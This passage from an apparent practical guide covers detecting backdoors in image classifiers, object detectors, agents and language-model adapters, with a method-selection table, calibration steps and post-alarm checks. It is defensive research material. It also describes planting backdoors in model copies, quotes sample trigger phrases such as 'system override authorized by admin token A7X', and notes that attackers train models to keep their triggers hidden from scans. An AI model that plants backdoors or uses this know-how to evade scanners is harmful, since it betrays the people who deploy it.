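8. Which triggers matter most? This depends on what an attacker could change in the input. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but would have to alter the entire scene to imitate a photo filter. Trigger inversion for patches therefore covers the main risk for a camera system. If strangers can upload image files, filters are just as easy to use, and weight analysis becomes a better first choice. In a chat model, a topic can act as a trigger without any help from the attacker, because ordinary users will bring it up.

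The table shows which methods to choose based on the answers. "Measured" means researchers have tested the methods on this kind of model, though rarely in the order listed.

| What the user has | First method | Second method | Main blind spot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with about 50 or more reference models of its architecture | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion | Training or backdoors unlike those of the reference models | Measured |
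| Classifier with clean inputs but few or no reference models | Trigger inversion | MM-BD | Large triggers and photo filters | Measured, but MM-BD did badly on TrojAI models |
| Classifier with neither | MM-BD | Outlier test on the last layer | Several target classes | Measured, with very uneven results |
| Object detector | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis, if there are reference models | Triggers other than patches | Measured on common designs |
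| Control agent with a simulator and reference agents | Response analysis with derivatives | Weight analysis | Dangers that the reference agents never met | Measured, mainly in grid worlds |
| Fine-tuned language model or adapter with a trusted base | Weight difference | Trial prefixes | Triggers defined by meaning | Measured, mostly on small models |
| Language model without a trusted base | Leak-based scanner | BAIT | Behaviour without a fixed text | Measured up to 14 billion parameters |
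| Interface that returns probabilities | BAIT | Trial prefixes | Behaviour without a fixed text | BAIT measured on three closed models |
| Interface that returns only answers | Trial inputs | Monitoring during use | Any trigger the user does not think of | Inferred |

### Five cases

A user checking a small image classifier might have 200 reference models with the same architecture and training recipe, half of them backdoored. The user can set 50 aside, fit the sorted and unsorted versions of the linear weight classifier on the other 150, and keep the version that does better on the 50. Measurements support this approach, since the linear method did very well on TrojAI image classifiers with fewer reference models per architecture. For a single model, it is also sensible to run trigger inversion whatever the weight score, but this advice is an inference.

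The reference models can also help to judge the patterns that inversion finds. TopoTrigger, another TrojAI method, searches for several different triggers, favours those that form one connected piece, and passes their shape, colour and success rate to a trained classifier. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in reference models. At that rate, going from 200 to 400 models would add only about 3%. If the 200 models are spread over ten architectures, there are probably too few of each for the linear method, and inversion should come first.

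A search like ODSCAN's is the method to use for an object detector of unfamiliar design when no reference models are available. This recommendation is inferred from ODSCAN's good results on four common designs. Adapting it to a new design may take some programming, because the scanner needs access to all the candidate boxes, including those normally left out of the detector's output, and a new design may produce them differently.

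The user also needs to know how easily a patch can fool a clean detector of this design. If the design is public, the user can train a few clean detectors and run the same search on them. If the suspect scores higher than ten clean detectors, that is only mild evidence of a backdoor, because an eleventh clean detector of the same kind would do so one time in 11. With 19 clean detectors, the chance falls to one in 20. Clean detectors of other designs are easier to find but make a weaker comparison.

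For an adapter to a 7-billion-parameter language model, the first step is to look up the rank in the adapter's configuration file, because weight thresholds depend on it. It is also better to scan the adapter before merging it with the base model. The choice of method then depends on how many other adapters for the same base model are available. If there are 100 or more labelled adapters made in the same way as the suspect, a classifier like PEFTGuard has the best measured results at this size. If there are only about six clean adapters, token scoring may find part of the trigger, but that is an inference for a model this large.

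An attacker can train a model to keep its trigger from topping the token ranking. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that in all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned. A user can therefore also check the separate ranking for each place, although these rankings will contain many more harmless candidates to test.

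The user should also run the adapted model. Lelle's behavioural test puts various prefixes before ordinary prompts and measures how often the prefixes change the answer on average and how far the most effective prefix stands out from the others. If nine prefixes each change 2% of the answers and a tenth changes 90%, the average is only 10.8%, but the tenth prefix is clearly unusual. Even when no prefix resembled the trigger, the test caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms, though there were only four clean adapters.

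The prefixes should include everyday words as well as rare terms, because a Llama model trained on the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" learned to react to "per" instead of "RFC". With another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the second statistic failed completely. Lelle's adapters could give only two answers. If an adapter writes free text, the user has to decide what counts as a changed answer and choose a new threshold.

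For a large chat model with no trusted base, the user can first run the leak-based scanner, which looks for the trigger, and then BAIT, which looks for the target text. Using both should catch more backdoors than using one, but this too is an inference. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion parameters as a gap in TrojAI's work. Applying either method to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters goes well beyond the evidence.

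Neither method suits a trigger defined by a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that the model with the Harry Potter backdoor generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. The paper's activation comparison ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A user with a similar clean model could sort leaked texts this way and read the first few dozen.

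Microsoft says its scanner may miss fingerprint triggers, which developers plant so they can later prove a model is theirs. The user should ask the vendor whether the model has any, because another scanner might report one as an attack.

If a language model is reachable only through an interface, the user can run BAIT if the interface returns probabilities and lets the user choose how the answer begins. If it returns only text, the user can try prefixes that an attacker might plausibly choose for the application. Testing every possible trigger is impractical, because two words from a list of 7,000 can form 49 million triggers, which would take 57 days to test on a single prompt at ten queries a second. An image classifier behind an interface is slightly easier to protect, because an input check such as STRIP needs only the model's predictions.

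A better option would be to get the vendor to let an independent tester scan the weights. The contract should also require notice of every new version, since the vendor could otherwise replace the tested model without the user knowing. This advice is an inference from what the methods require.

### Calibrating the scanner

A score is hard to interpret until the user knows how similar clean models score. One way to find out is to plant backdoors on purpose:

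1. Choose a model close to the suspect in architecture, size and task, and fine-tune many copies of it with different random seeds.
2. Plant backdoors in half of the copies, using several kinds of trigger and different numbers of poisoned examples.
3. Set the alarm threshold on the clean copies.
4. For each kind of trigger, fit the scanner without examples of that kind and measure how many it catches.
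5. Fix all the settings, then scan the suspect.

The clean copies should differ from the backdoored ones only in the backdoor. In *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of adapters for text-to-image models, the scanner's scores before normalisation depended on how much data an adapter was trained on. One attack used far more data than the ordinary clean adapters, so high scores for that attack could partly reflect the amount of training. The study therefore trained 120 clean adapters for each applicable attack, using the same settings as for the backdoored ones. The scanner raised no false alarms on these adapters at thresholds fixed beforehand.

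Planted backdoors should include weak ones, which can be made by using fewer poisoned examples. In Lelle's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked 31% of the time on average after 15 poisoned examples, 73% after 20 and 94% after 24. In the larger model, five examples were enough for 58%. The right numbers of examples therefore have to be found by trial for each model, measuring the attack success rate of every copy.

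For the third step, suppose the user has 100 clean copies and can accept a false positive rate of 5%. The threshold then goes between the fifth and sixth highest clean scores. A separate set of clean copies is needed to check it. If none of *n* such copies sets off an alarm, the true false positive rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector raises no false alarms on a set of clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% if 10 models were tested, 9.5% for 30, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300 (95% upper confidence bounds). A user who can train only ten clean models therefore has weak evidence for a claim of "no false alarms".

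Testing on familiar triggers can overstate how well a scanner handles new ones, as it did for PEFTGuard, so the fourth step gives a more realistic estimate. If a scanner catches 95% of patches and 90% of filters when it has seen both, but only 40% of filters when it has seen only patches, the 40% figure is the best guide to how it will do on a trigger nobody anticipated.

Fine-tuning dozens of copies of a large language model may take too much compute. Planting the backdoors in adapters takes less, and for some methods a smaller model from the same family may be an adequate substitute. In Lelle's study, the substitution would have worked for the behavioural test but not for the weight statistic.

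### After an alarm

If the scanner returns a candidate trigger, the user should test it on clean inputs that weren't used in the search and compare it with random patterns of the same size or random phrases of the same length. If the candidate makes the model assign 96 of 100 new images to the same class, and random patches do so for only three, the pattern is a real weakness of the model, but it could have arisen in ordinary training instead of being planted. A candidate text trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In *TokenScanner*, most fragments of the trigger and many similar tokens also activated the backdoor.

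A simple way to check whether a candidate trigger is natural is to try it on clean models for the same task. If it works on them too, it probably comes from the task or the training data. If it works only on the suspect model, it is more likely to have been planted. This inference can be wrong if the clean models were trained on different data.

Ex-Ray, which Reese and colleagues describe, is a tested alternative for image classifiers. It compares the candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. First, it looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped between images of the two classes to swap the model's answers. It then finds the neurons that distinguish clean images of the first class from the same images with the trigger added. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural.

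For example, suppose neurons 3, 8, 20 and 41 distinguish cats from dogs. A patch that makes the model mistake cats for dogs through neurons 3, 8 and 20 is probably a dog-like feature, but one that works through neurons 57 and 90 is suspicious. Adding Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse, 17% to 41% for ABS, and 2% to 15% for an SRI scanner.

Evidence of a backdoor is more convincing if people can recognise the trigger. TrojAI's testers built a tool called FEUD, which reconstructs a patch, then uses one model to describe it in words and another to redraw it more naturally. In a competition, survey participants had to identify each trigger from eight options. Of those who saw FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, worse than guessing. The user should keep the original reconstruction as evidence, because a redrawn picture may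 no longer activate the backdoor.

Weight analysis may raise an alarm without identifying a trigger to test. The next step is to search for one by inversion or, for a language model, with one of the searches for hidden text. If that finds nothing, the alarm remains unexplained, and the user can switch to a similar model from another source if one is available. Otherwise, the user has to weigh the calibrated false positive rate against the harm a backdoor could do.

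If the tests confirm a backdoor, the safest response is to stop using the model, keep a copy of the file and inform the vendor or repository. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. For language models, TrojAI measured removal by multiplying the relative reduction in attack success rate by the share of its original general knowledge test score that the model kept. A perfect repair would score 1, and the best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52.

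### After a clean result

A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on the scanner's detection rate for that kind of backdoor. Suppose 1% of models like the suspect are backdoored and the scanner falsely flags 5% of clean models. If it catches 80% of the backdoors, the probability after a clean result is

0.01 × 0.20 / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

If the scan catches only 30% of backdoors, the result is 0.7%, hardly better than before. The record of a scan should therefore list the triggers and targets it covered, the time it ran and the detection rates from calibration.

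The scan should use the version of the model that will be deployed, run on the same hardware and software as in deployment, and be repeated after each update. A result for the original file may not hold after compression or a change of numerical format, and CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) showed that identical weights can behave harmlessly on one type of hardware and run a hidden command on another.

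Some backdoors will still get through, so it makes sense to limit the damage they could do. A backdoored language model is less dangerous if it can only draft text than if it can delete files or send payments. Logging inputs and outputs also helps, because a trigger an attacker uses will appear in the log, even if no scanner could have found it.

### Official recommendations

The final TrojAI report gives similar advice for organisations as a whole. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use, and several layers of protection, including checks on where models come from, input filters and continuous monitoring. They say a risk assessment should always accompany the scanning tools. Microsoft recommends its scanner as part of a wider defence.

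Training 50 or 100 reference models to check one download is rarely worthwhile for an individual buyer. A certification body could also help here by training them once for each popular architecture and using them to check every model with that architecture.

The report suggests screening models by their weights and then verifying the suspicious ones by inversion, as in the first row of the table above, but presents this as future work. It also warns that weight analysis works less well on large models, though PEFTGuard's results suggest that this is less of a problem for adapters.

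*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's standard terms for attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. Using these terms in contracts and test reports makes it easier to specify what a vendor has to test. A vendor can show that it ran a named method on a particular file, with a stated threshold and known detection rates for each kind of trigger, but no current scanner can verify a promise that a model is "free of backdoors".
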